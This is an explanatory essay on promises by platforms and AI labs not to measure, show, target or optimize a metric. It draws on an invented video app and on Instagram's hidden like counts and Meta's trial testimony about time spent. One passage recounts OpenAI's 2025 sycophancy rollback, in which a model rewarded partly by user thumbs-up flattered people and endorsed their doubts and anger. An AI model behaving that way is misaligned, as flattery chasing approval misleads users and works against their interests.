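# Promises not to measure or optimize a quantity, and whether outsiders can check them

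## What it means to measure, target or optimize a number

Companies that run social media and AI products sometimes make negative commitments, which are public promises not to collect, show, target or optimize a stated quantity. A platform may announce that it no longer tries to increase the time users spend on it, or it may stop showing like counts. An AI lab may promise never to train its models on a particular signal. The quantity is usually a metric, a number computed from records of how people or systems behave, such as minutes per user per day.

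A company can give up one of these activities and continue the others. For example, the owner of Lantern, an invented video app, has pledged, "We do not optimize for minutes watched." The owner can do at least six things with minutes watched, and ruling out each one would take a separate promise.

| Use of the number | The promise that would end it at Lantern |
|---|---|
| Collecting it | "We do not record how long anyone watches." |
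| Showing it to users | "Nobody sees a watch-time figure in the app." |
| Reporting it to managers | "Watch time appears in no internal report." |
| Setting it as a goal | "We ask no team to raise watch time." |
| Using it in launch decisions | "Watch time plays no part in which changes we release." |
| Feeding it to an algorithm | "No ranking or training algorithm takes in watch time." |

The pledge, read narrowly, covers only the bottom row. Lantern's engineers delete minutes from the formula that orders the videos, but the other five uses continue and can still change the app considerably.

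### From the phone to the dashboard

Minutes watched begins as telemetry, data that a product automatically records about its own use and sends to its maker. Mozilla publicly documents the telemetry system in its Firefox browser. Firefox sends Mozilla small packets, called pings, that contain device details, measurements and events. The data includes session lengths. Mozilla's servers store the pings, and software condenses them daily into smaller tables that are faster to search. Staff view the results in a tool that most companies would call a dashboard.

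Lantern's app logs one event when a video starts and another when it stops. A nightly job adds up the time between them, and by morning a manager can read that the average user watched for 41 minutes. That figure depends on what counts as a minute watched. Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Russian internet company VK, point out in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* that recorded watch time may stop at the length of the video or run past it when the video loops, depending on how the app logs it. A pledge about "minutes watched" depends on the same choice, and it does not clearly cover a second metric that counts loops differently.

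A promise not to collect minutes looks like the most thorough of the six, because every other use needs a number. But the company may still be able to estimate minutes from other records. Mozilla, for example, keeps server logs for some services separately from the telemetry that its products send, and condenses both into tables. Lantern's servers have to send each video in pieces, so a log of pieces sent would give a decent estimate of minutes even after the app had stopped timing anyone. Not collecting minutes also has a drawback, because a company with no record of them cannot tell whether some of its users are up watching until four in the morning.

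Showing the number influences people directly, without an algorithm. If Lantern prints "total hours watched" under each video, creators have a reason to make longer ones. If it congratulates viewers on watching half an hour a day for seven days in a row, some will make sure they watch that much. A notice that an hour has passed might lead them to watch less. Reporting the number to managers has a less obvious effect. If a weekly report opens with minutes watched, any team whose work lowered them has to explain why, even if nobody told the team to raise them.

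### Goals and launch decisions

A goal is a metric that staff are told to raise and are judged by. Suppose Lantern sets a goal of 45 minutes of viewing a day by December. A designer with that goal can think of playing the next video automatically without using a formula. If Lantern drops the goal, the designer may well propose something else. But the proposal still has to pass a test, and Lantern may use minutes watched to decide whether it passes.

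An A/B test gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their metrics. Because the groups are random, a reliable difference between them must come from the change. Netflix runs thousands of these tests a year, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025). That is too many to debate each one from scratch, so companies write decision rules for whether to release a change to everyone or drop it. The simplest rule is to launch whichever version most improves the "north star", the outcome that the business ultimately wants, such as subscribers who stay. Since retention takes months to show, a rule may rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure. The proxy is often engagement, which is what users do in a product, such as viewing, clicking, replying and returning, taken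 as a measure of success. Using 123 past tests, Chou and colleagues estimated that a new rule would have raised the cumulative gain in Netflix's north star by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

A number can shape product decisions without anybody trying to raise it. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a decision rule at Spotify that uses four kinds of metric. Success metrics are those a team hopes to improve. Guardrail metrics must not fall by more than a set margin. Deterioration metrics are monitored for significant declines, and quality metrics are used to check that the test ran properly. In the paper's example, a team tries to increase minutes of music played, with minutes of podcasts as the guardrail. Both are also deterioration metrics, because Spotify monitors every success and guardrail metric for declines.

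Lantern could therefore move minutes from the first category to the second and truthfully announce that no team is trying to raise them. Any change that reduces minutes too much would still fail.

The veto can extend to changes that have nothing to do with viewers. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, write about "neutral launches" at Meta, such as software upgrades and moves to new infrastructure, where the hope is that the main metrics stay put. They propose to judge each one by its expected loss, which is the chance that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. With a measured effect m and a standard error s, the formula is

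expected loss = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. An expected loss above 1% of the metric blocks the launch, and one between 0.3% and 1% sends it to review. The 1% line reproduced what an expert committee had decided in 17 past cases, 14 launches and three refusals. Now let Lantern replace the software library that plays its videos, and let the test show minutes down by 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The expected loss comes to about 0.54%. A piece of plumbing goes to review because of what it may do to minutes.

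The judge can also be an AI agent. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that read A/B results for an industrial recommender and return a verdict of keep, extend or discard. If a guardrail trips, the case goes to human review, where a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a moderate loss. Telling staff what to care about would have limited effect in such a system, because the thresholds encode the priorities.

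### Ranking and training

The sixth use is what people usually mean by "the algorithm". *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines recommender systems as the algorithms that select, filter and personalize content. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces four stages of this work through the published code of X, formerly Twitter. Sourcing gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for one user. Ranking predicts how that user would react to each. Some filtering happens before ranking and some after it, to drop stale posts, posts the user has seen before and anything marked unsafe. Finally, mixing adds the advertisements and assembles the page.

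Ranking has two steps. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) separates forecasting each reaction from setting the weight that each predicted reaction carries in the final score, which is the platform's own judgment. The score is a weighted sum. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a predicted reply counts for 5.0, down from 13.5. That change can reorder the feed even if nobody behaves differently. A ranking algorithm's objective is the quantity it is built to increase.

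Suppose Lantern scores each video as the predicted minutes watched plus 20 times the predicted chance of a like. A long compilation with 4 predicted minutes and a 2% chance of a like scores 4.4. A short film with 1.5 predicted minutes and a 10% chance scores 3.5, so the compilation ranks first. If Lantern drops minutes from the formula, the scores become 0.4 and 2.0, and the film ranks first.

Engineers have a practical reason to include watch time in what a recommender optimizes. In an app that plays videos automatically, every video shown yields a watch time, while likes and comments are sparse, as Gulevskaia and colleagues observe. Arvind Narayanan argues more generally in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that a platform may care about revenue or contented users but has no good way to connect those aims to the choice of one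 post at one moment, whereas it can judge every post by engagement.

AI models learn from rewards in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. A program or model that does the rating is called a grader. The choice of signals and their relative weights determines how the model behaves, much as the weights in a feed determine its order. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other changes. Some expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and the A/B test looked good, so OpenAI launched it. The model turned out to flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it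 within days. The A/B test had measured "usage patterns" as well as ratings, so OpenAI had used data from users both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it.

If Lantern added a chat assistant and a grader that awarded points whenever the viewer went on to watch another video, Lantern would again be rewarding time spent in the app, regardless of any changes to the feed. The six uses also apply to signals inside AI training. A lab can record a model's written reasoning (the text it produces while working toward an answer), show it to users and study it, and still promise not to give it to any grader.

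### When a system optimizes for a quantity

"Optimize" is a loose word, and a company under pressure will be tempted to use it loosely. A tighter definition can start from work on privacy. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, wanted to know when a program uses a sensitive fact, such as a customer's pregnancy, that it may never have received directly. They looked for intermediate results inside the program with two properties. The result is a proxy for the fact if the two are strongly associated, and the program uses the result if it has a causal influence on the output. Their idea of use carries over to metrics:

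A system optimizes for a quantity q if changing the recorded value of q, with everything else fixed, would change what the system selects or rewards.

Let f(q, x) be what the system picks when the records show q and all other records are x. The system optimizes for q if f(q, x) differs from f(q′, x) for some values of q, q′ and x that could really occur. The test changes only the record of q because if a viewer had actually stayed longer, there might also have been more likes, and nobody could tell which of the two had changed the ranking.

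Lantern's old formula fails this test, which makes it a case of direct use. If the logs had shown one minute for the compilation instead of four, its predicted minutes would have dropped, its score would have been about 1.4, and the film would have ranked first. Under the new formula, the same change to the logs does not affect the order, provided that past minutes do not help to predict likes either.

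The same test applies to the choice between versions of the app as well as the choice between videos. Suppose a new home screen raised minutes by 2% and Lantern released it. If Lantern would not have released it had minutes fallen by 2%, with every other metric the same, then Lantern optimizes for minutes through its launch decisions, even though the ranking code never mentions them. After enough launches, the surviving design will be one that keeps people in the app. *DADF* (2026) describes a real case, in which tests of a new watch-time model used time spent per device as the primary metric. The metric rose by 0.649%, 0.235% and 0.199% in three parts of the system, and the model then went out to all traffic.

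The definition is broad. It includes a company that uses minutes to make people watch less, so interpreting any result fairly also requires knowing the direction of the effect. It also includes an app that uses past watch time only to guess what someone will like, which many people would not call optimizing for minutes. And a guardrail that trips once a year fails the test only on that day. These problems are reasons to ask exactly how a company uses the number, and they seem more manageable than having no test at all.

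Influence through a correlated proxy is a harder case because the test comes out negative. Lantern could rank videos by the chance that a viewer finishes them, or by likes that arrive late in the video, when the viewer must still be watching. Editing the recorded minutes would change nothing, yet the app might still fill up with videos that keep people watching. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a step of this kind on a platform with tens of millions of daily users in each test group. Engineers raised the scores of videos whose likes tend to come later, and watch time rose by 0.13% and interactions by 3.5%.

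At VK, by contrast, Gulevskaia and colleagues put a better predictor of watch time into a live ranking system, and people got through 31.16 videos per session instead of 28.52, but total viewing time, which the team kept as a guardrail, changed by only −0.03%. Total viewing time can stay flat when a ranking system uses watch time directly, and it can rise after a change aimed at likes, so its trend is poor evidence of whether a company has kept a promise not to optimize for it.

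A pledge could also cover proxies for the quantity it names, but Datta and colleagues did not think that every proxy is objectionable, and their method leaves that decision to human judgment. They also describe a masked case, in which a retailer infers which customers are pregnant but sends the same advertisements to some others, so that the pattern disappears from the results. Outside testing cannot easily distinguish this from innocent behavior, so they examine the program's code instead. Choosing which proxies to ban is harder for a video app, because almost any sign that people enjoy a video will correlate with how long they watch it. A ban on everything correlated with minutes watched would leave Lantern with very little to rank by. Most AI systems need some metric to define their objective, and Stray and colleagues ask what recommenders should optimize for if not engagement.

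### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law gives a well-known reason to drop a target: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 described how monetary metrics broke down after central banks adopted them as targets, and credits the popular wording to Strathern in 1997. YouTube, for example, optimized its ranking for clicks before 2012, and according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, misleading or sexualized thumbnails spread across the site until the company changed its target.

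How badly a target goes wrong depends on the gap between the metric and what it stands for. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed a mathematical case in which over-optimization occurs when this gap has a heavy tail, meaning that very large mismatches are not especially rare. The gap between minutes watched and enjoyment plausibly has such a tail. Most people who watch for 20 minutes are enjoying themselves, but a few of the longest sessions belong to people who fell asleep or could not stop, and an algorithm that maximizes minutes watched will produce more of those sessions.

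The law also gives a reason to keep measuring. A number that nobody targets can remain informative, and an owner who has stopped targeting minutes watched may still want to track them to see whether viewing has become excessive. So a promise to stop collecting a number is not always better for users than a promise to stop targeting it.

### What a promise has to specify

Lantern's pledge has seven words. To know what it rules out, a reader would need answers to five questions.

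- Which quantity? "Minutes watched" might or might not include completed videos, sessions per day or the time spent scrolling between videos.
- Which use? Removing minutes from the ranking formula, from staff goals and from launch decisions are separate acts, and "optimize" could refer to any of them.
- Which product? The main feed may comply while the television app, the notifications and the chat assistant do not.
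- Until when? A pledge in the present tense has no end date and no notice period. Lantern could change the formula on Monday and leave the sentence on its website.
- Who would notice a breach? Publishing the code helps less than one might expect. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's public code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. They could read the rule that marks down posts from accounts a user does not follow, for example, but could not tell whether the live system applies the default factor of 0.75. If Lantern's launch committee turned down a change because minutes fell, the evidence would be a test result and perhaps a line in somebody's notes, all of it inside the company.

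## Hiding a number from users: like and dislike counts

A promise not to show a number is the easiest negative commitment to check, because anyone with an account can look for the number without reading any code. If Instagram announces that like counts are gone and a user still sees one under a photo, the company has broken its promise. But a company can hide a count from some users and not others, and it can keep using the count in all the other ways it did before.

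### Instagram's tests, 2019 to 2021

In April 2019 Instagram announced a test that hid the total number of likes on other people's posts. Users could still see the totals on their own posts, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. The test began in Canada and spread to six more countries, including Brazil and Japan. In July the company said it wanted followers to focus on photos and videos instead of likes, as Good Morning America later reported. By November, when the test reached the United States, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was talking about young people, saying he wanted to "depressurize" the app and make it less of a competition.

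Facebook, which has the same owner, began a similar test in Australia that September and also hid video view counts (Abril, 2019, *Facebook Joins Instagram in Testing Hiding 'Likes' From Posts*). Newslaundry's *Can hiding likes make Facebook fairer and rein in fake news?* (2019) points out that a patient reader could still count a post's likes, because one click opened the list of people who had liked it.

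Instagram planned to hide like counts for everyone in early 2020 but did not. In April 2021 it instead began testing an option to hide them, and on May 26 it made that option available to everyone, off by default. Instagram (2021) explained that some people had benefited from not seeing the counts, while others had found it annoying because they used likes to tell what was popular.

### What Project Daisy found

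The company called the experiment Project Daisy internally. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents about it in 2021, and researchers at Harvard published many of the results in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023). From November 14 to December 25, 2019, Instagram gave 12% of its monthly users the version with hidden counts. Its staff called this a network test, which usually means giving a change to clusters of connected people. Clustering matters here because a teenager gets little relief from hidden counts if all her friends can still see them.

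| Outcome on Instagram, all ages | Change with counts hidden | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | −0.29% | ±0.24 points |
| Likes | −1.16% | ±0.32 points |
| Comments | −2.13% | ±0.70 points |
| Posts added to the feed | +2.6% | ±5.2 points |
| Clicks on ads (last two weeks) | −0.92% | ±0.30 points |
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 points |

These are small effects. For someone who spends half an hour a day on Instagram, a fall of 0.29% is about five seconds. Among teenagers, the change in time spent was even smaller and could have been zero.

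Instagram had also hoped that people would post more freely. In earlier research, 37% of teenagers had given the fear of too few likes or comments as a reason for abandoning a post. The test did not detect an increase in posting, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out, especially for teenagers, where the margin of error was 29 percentage points.

Instagram also surveyed users before the test and in its third and seventh weeks. By week seven, roughly 2,800 teenagers with hidden counts cared a little less about the likes they received than did roughly 2,700 in the control group (2.80 against 2.92, apparently on a five-point scale). They also compared their likes with other people's less often (2.44 against 2.64). Both differences had an effect size of r = 0.07. If r is the usual correlation coefficient, hiding the counts explains about 0.5% of the variation in the answers.

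Hiding like counts did not measurably change teenagers' well-being. Teenagers rated how good they had felt when looking at their feed, and the average was 3.51 with hidden counts and 3.52 with visible ones. A survey of that size would very probably have detected a difference of a tenth of a point, so this is decent evidence that the average effect over seven weeks was close to zero. It can't rule out a larger benefit for a minority. In a separate survey of 36,000 teenagers, 27% of the girls reported that other people's like counts often or very often made them feel worse about themselves.

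The summary of the *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* nevertheless credits Project Daisy with positive effects on teenagers' well-being. The favorable answers came from a different question, which asked whether Instagram would be better or worse if people could see only their own likes. Teenagers who had tried the hidden counts rated the idea higher, at 3.30 against 3.12. These ratings measure approval of the design, and people can approve of a design that does not make them feel better. The documents' strongest result on something closer to well-being comes from a larger survey in spring 2020, in which the company's researchers credited Daisy with a 2% reduction in negative social comparison.

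Facebook's tests, on 20,732 and then 8,275 people in Australia, had similar results. With counts hidden, users worried somewhat less that someone might judge their posts, but their general well-being was about the same. Among younger users, it was 2.95 with hidden counts and 3.00 with visible ones. Sessions fell by 0.45% and reshared posts by 1.67%.

Mosseri's public account in 2021 fits these numbers. He told reporters that the tests had polarized opinion but had not shown particular changes in psychological well-being, according to TechCentral. Employees had told Mark Zuckerberg the same about well-being in 2020, on a slide that read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* later reported the slide, and Screenagers, a site about children and screens, quotes it.

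### Why the default changed

The small effect of hidden counts on well-being looks like a reasonable ground for dropping them, but the leaked documents also contain a commercial one. Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching hidden counts on Instagram on March 3, 2020. They admitted that the case was "a judgment call" and relied on the favorable response from policy makers, the press and academics. A later document set out two options: launch with more research and some adjustments, or block the launch because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Revenue served as a guardrail, much like the metrics that can stop a launch at Spotify.

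In their court case against Meta, state attorneys general later presented evidence that the company had expected hidden likes to cost 1% of advertising revenue and had then declined to make them the default, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. Meta has long maintained that the study was inconclusive. The leaked figures fit both accounts, because the benefits were slight and the revenue loss could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. The documents do not show whether Meta based its decision on the lost revenue or the weak results.

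The optional setting was a much weaker measure than the one Instagram had tested. Ben Grosser, an artist who released a browser extension in 2012 that hides the numbers on Facebook, counted six taps through the menus to hide other people's likes. In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he also objects that Instagram made claims about its findings without publishing evidence. Very few people may use an optional setting. A former data scientist at the company testified in 2026 that when Instagram offered teenagers an opt-in reminder to take a break from scrolling, 0.165% of them turned it on. It is also hard to learn from an optional setting how hiding counts affects people, because those who choose to hide likes are likely to be the ones who mind them most.

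In August 2026 Meta agreed, as part of a settlement with the states, to go back to hiding like counts by default for users under 18 in the participating states (Meta, 2026). The new default also hides the counts on users' own posts, which Project Daisy always let them see, so the 2019 results may not predict its effects. An independent auditor will check compliance with the agreement each year for five years.

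### YouTube's dislikes and X's likes

YouTube removed public dislike counts in November 2021, saying it wanted to protect creators from "dislike attacks", in which people work together to drive up the number of dislikes on someone's videos. Small channels suffered a higher proportion of these attacks. In an experiment earlier that year, viewers could still press the dislike button but could not see the total, and YouTube reported that attacks became less common. The announcement gives no sample size and no figure for the reduction, so an outsider cannot tell whether attacks fell by 5% or by half. YouTube also acknowledged that some viewers had used the count to decide whether a video was worth watching. They can no longer see, for example, that a repair tutorial has thousands of dislikes and so probably does not work.

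When X made likes private in June 2024, it hid the names of the people who had liked a post from everyone except the post's author, but still showed the total. Facebook's Australian test had hidden the total and left the names visible.

Private likes could plausibly encourage people to like posts they would not want to endorse in public. Researchers studied 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts from before and after X made likes private, and reported in January 2026 that they could not detect this effect. They compared accounts whose posts were risky to endorse, such as partisan ones, with safer accounts, and likes with reposts. In a companion survey, 203 X users said they were modestly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the average likelihood of liking them did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that people may not act on their intentions, or that a small set of very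 active or automated accounts may produce much of the liking.

| Case | What disappeared | Who could still see it | Use in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram tests, from 2019 | Like totals on other people's posts | The person who posted, and the company | Continued: in June 2021 Mosseri listed likes among the actions the feed tries to predict |
| YouTube, 2021 | Dislike totals | The video's creator, and the company | Continued: a dislike still adjusts the viewer's recommendations |
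| X, 2024 | Names of people who liked a post | The post's author, and the company | Continued: X's published code scores posts partly by the predicted chance of a like |
| Meta's default for teenagers, 2026 | Like totals on all posts, including one's own | Adults, teenagers who change the setting, and the company | Not covered by the promise to hide likes |

None of the three companies promised to stop using the number. Meta's settlement treats hiding the number and using it as separate matters. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems do not personalize, but only if they or a parent ask for it. During Project Daisy, Facebook kept likes in its internal reports, and staff tracked how hiding the counts affected an engagement score that included likes.

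### When a platform hides likes and ranks by them

Suppose Lantern, the invented video app, hides likes from everyone, including the people who make the videos, but still ranks videos by the predicted chance of a like. The short film stays ahead of the long compilation, as it did when the totals were public. Lantern would keep a promise not to show likes but break a promise not to optimize for them, because editing the recorded likes would change the order of the videos.

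Hiding the counts does let viewers make up their own minds about a video without knowing that 40,000 people loved it. Visible counts influence people. In an experiment with 628 Americans on a purpose-built news feed, people were more likely to like and share a post when it displayed higher numbers. Creators also gain some privacy because the public no longer sees when a post flops, which one participant in Instagram's research looked forward to.

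But the feed still rewards videos that attract likes. A creator whose videos get few likes will reach fewer people and will notice when her views drop. She may then worry about views instead, with less idea of what went wrong.

Hiding the total may even make likes more useful to Lantern. When viewers can see the total, earlier likes influence some of their own. When they can't, each like is closer to an independent opinion and should better predict what other people will enjoy. Similarly, fewer organized attacks on YouTube should mean that dislikes better reflect what viewers thought. Hiding a count can therefore benefit users while giving the company more reason to rank by it.

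Hiding the counts also removes evidence. While Lantern's totals were public, a researcher could record which videos the app put first and check whether they had the most likes. That comparison would not have proved anything about the formula, since good videos may attract likes and rank highly for other reasons, but it was a start, and now only Lantern can make it. YouTube's change similarly made it harder to study which videos viewers reject, because only YouTube and each video's creator can now see the exact figures.

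The researchers could study 154,122 posts because X had left the like totals in place when it removed the names of the accounts that liked each post. Without those names, it is hard to test one of their explanations for the result, that a few hyperactive or automated accounts do much of the liking. A platform could avoid some of this loss of data by hiding a count in its app but still supplying it to researchers.

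## Dropping time spent as a company goal: Meta's claim in court

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that he did not give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*). Anyone can open Instagram to see whether it shows like counts, but they can't check this claim that way, because the feed could look the same whether its designers were trying to increase time spent or pursuing another goal. The evidence is in Meta's planning documents, performance reviews and pay records.

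The claim is also narrow, because it covers only setting time spent as a goal. It would still be true if Meta recorded time spent, discussed it in weekly reports, consulted it before each launch and built it into the ranking formula. Read strictly, it covers only the goals that Zuckerberg himself gives to one team. In written answers to senators, Meta (2023) said more broadly that its goal was not to keep people on the service "for a particular length of time," but that statement would still allow the company to try to keep them on longer.

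Two trials in early 2026 made some of the internal records public. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley blamed Instagram and YouTube for harming her mental health as a child. In New Mexico, the state's attorney general accused Meta of breaking consumer protection law by failing to disclose what it knew about addiction and child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

### The documents shown to jurors

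Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the Los Angeles jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal for 2016 of increasing users' time spent by 12%, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). "I think earlier on in the company we had goals around this," Zuckerberg testified on February 18, as quoted in Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). He added that at some point he had decided he did not want teams to have specific goals for time.

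He testified under oath in a pretrial deposition, recorded in 2025 and shown to New Mexico's jurors in March 2026. Time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals," he said, but "sometime during 2017 and beyond" Meta had moved to "other metrics" (Lee, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, 2026). In January 2018, he publicly announced that product teams would have a new goal, more meaningful social interactions (Fortune, 2018).

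The 2015 email therefore fits Zuckerberg's account. It shows that Meta once had a goal for time spent, which he admits, but not whether Meta still had one in 2020. Most of the other documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, according to Luciano-Adams. Those are harder to interpret because they fall around the supposed changeover. A slide from 2017 might be left over from the old system, or it might indicate that the change was slower than Zuckerberg remembers.

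Two documents from 2022 are a bigger problem for Meta. One listed "milestones" for Instagram that had average daily use growing from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. That is a rise of 15% in three years, or a little under 5% a year, well below the 12% Zuckerberg had wanted in a single year. He denied that the milestones were goals and, according to KQ2, described them as growth Meta would expect if it did its job well. Quartz quotes him as adding, "I'm not trying to maximize time spent in a given month," and reports that he rejected any suggestion that his testimony had been inaccurate.

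The other document was a performance review of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, in which he said his primary goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens." This is the strongest exhibit against Meta's claim, because a company uses performance reviews to judge its staff by their goals. Meta can reply that the goal was relevance, with time as one of two ways to measure it, and that one executive's review is not a goal for a team. That reply is partly fair, but if more time spent counts as more relevance, a manager who wants a good review has a reason to increase time spent. The reports from the trial do not show whether Mosseri's rating or pay depended on time spent.

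*Daily Journal* quotes the statement to Congress without a date, and also describes questions about testimony that Zuckerberg gave in March 2021. The date matters because documents from 2022 could contradict a statement he made in 2024, but could contradict a present-tense statement from 2021 only if Instagram was already doing the same thing then.

Jurors also saw a message in which someone at Meta described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement." Zuckerberg disputed that description too. Even if it is accurate, it is about what the ranking system optimizes for, and Meta could keep time spent in the ranking formula without setting staff goals for it.

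### Time as a proxy for value

Zuckerberg explained Meta's continued interest in time spent by calling it a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable. He argued that people will do something more if it is useful, and that noticing this is different from asking a team to make them do it more. He also told the jury that time spent is one of the few ways companies can measure themselves against competitors.

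Lanier asked whether doing something more could also be a sign of addiction. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered, then agreed that it could be true in general but not in this case. The proxy argument is weak here because minutes go up both when people enjoy Instagram and when they cannot put it down. A company that uses minutes to judge value therefore needs other evidence to tell which is happening. Surveys might supply some, but without such evidence, pursuing value as measured by time is close to pursuing time itself.

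Zuckerberg also made a commercial argument, saying that people assume maximizing attention is good for Meta, but users who are having a bad experience will leave, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*. That is a decent reason for Meta not to maximize time spent in the short term, but a weaker reason not to want steady growth over several years, which is what the milestones described.

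### Goal, forecast, milestone or indicator

Suppose a slide at Lantern, the invented video app, reads "45 minutes a day by December." We can better judge what kind of number this is by what happens if the average in December is only 41, because the wording alone doesn't settle it.

| What the 45 minutes is | Who uses it, and for what | What happens at 41 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Managers, to judge the people responsible for raising it | Ratings or bonuses suffer, and the team looks for ways to catch up |
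| A forecast | Planners, to decide how many servers to buy and how many ads to sell | The planners lower their next estimate |
| A milestone | Executives, to check whether a strategy is working | The executives review the strategy, and may press for more minutes |
| An indicator for investors | Executives, as a sign that the business is healthy | The executives explain the shortfall or talk about something else |

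One number can be used in several of these ways. A forecast can also become a goal, even if the slide stays the same, when a manager starts asking the design team why the figure is low. Milestones are especially likely to become goals like this. Zuckerberg's description, that good work should produce the expected minutes, suggests that a shortfall would be a sign of weaker work. Employees who knew that would have reason to treat 46 minutes as a target. But executives at any large company have to estimate future use in order to plan, and Meta could hardly build data centers without doing so.

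Pay records would be the most direct evidence. An investigator could look at the bonus formula, if there was one, and the written reasons for ratings. The investigator could also compare teams that did similarly on everything except minutes. If the teams with more minutes regularly got better ratings, minutes were a goal in practice, whatever the official documents called them.

Launch criteria would show whether time spent influenced product decisions. Changes that reduced time spent but improved something else are the useful cases to check, because a company that cares only about value should often approve them. In an earlier antitrust trial, Zuckerberg said he did not want a team to release a version of the algorithm just because people spent 20 more seconds in it, according to TechYes' *Meta doesn’t ‘optimize directly’ for time spent on its platform*. But the word "just" leaves open how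 much those 20 seconds should count.

Meta can point to one case in its favor. In late 2017 it began showing fewer viral videos on Facebook, and Fortune (2018) reported that time spent fell by roughly 5%. Entrepreneur puts the loss at an average of 2.1 minutes per user. A company with a rigid goal for time spent would have found that change difficult to approve. But this was a single launch, on Facebook, at the start of the period in question, and Meta stood to gain publicity from it. A full list of the launches Instagram approved or rejected after 2018, with the effect of each on time spent, would be much better evidence.

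The reaction to a missed number would probably be the easiest thing to find in old messages. If Instagram fell a minute short in some quarter, the messages could show whether anyone asked a product team for a plan to recover it or the planners just revised their spreadsheet.

A change of metric could also make the claim true without making much difference to users. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2021 that Facebook did not judge teams by time spent, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's claim, at least for Facebook. But he testified that it did rely on the number of sessions, or visits to the app, and on growth in users active over seven days. Someone who visits more often will usually spend more time there, so a team working toward more sessions could increase time spent without having a goal for it.

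Senator Chris Coons followed up by asking Facebook to list the metrics behind its product teams' performance and pay, and to state whether Harris was right. Meta answered in February 2023, 22 months after the hearing. It described its process as "holistic" and named safety, security, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content among employees' goals. It did not explain what counted as engagement. It responded to the question about Harris by referring Coons to its previous answer.

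### Instagram's sessions in the 2026 earnings call

On July 29, 2026, between the New Mexico jury's verdict and the opening of a federal trial, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors about a new ranking system for Reels, Instagram's short videos. She credited it with a 15 basis point increase in Instagram sessions, with "particular strength in reshares and time spent" (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). She called it the largest improvement Meta had ever made to Reels ranking in a single release.

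A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so if the figure is a relative increase, sessions rose by 0.15%. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would make about one extra visit every 67 days. But Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so even if each visited only once a day, the change would add 3 million visits a day.

Meta used sessions and time spent as indicators for investors. Li named "our ability to deliver engaging experiences" as one of the two main factors behind revenue, and reported that global time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year. She also described reshares and time as signs that the system was matching people with the right content. Zuckerberg had made the same argument about proxies in court.

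On the call, Meta attributed a 0.15% rise to one release. It almost certainly ran an A/B test to do so, since ordinary daily variation would hide such a small change. The people deciding on the release would then have had the results for sessions and time, but this doesn't prove that those results determined the decision. The document Meta's staff wrote before the test is the one to ask for, because it should list the metrics that counted as success. If sessions were on that list, they were a launch criterion, and if the ranking team's ratings for that half-year also depended on them, they were a goal too.

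The call is compatible with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress, because Li did not mention any team's goals. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that Meta lost interest in time spent on its apps after 2017. Early in 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta did not normally share figures for time spent because "they're not the best way of understanding engagement," as *Entrepreneur* reported. But he later brought up such figures himself, telling investors that Reels had increased time on Instagram by 24%, according to FOX 29's *People spent 24% more time on Instagram after launch of AI-powered Reels*. In July 2025 he credited better recommendations with a 6% rise in time on Instagram in one quarter, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025).

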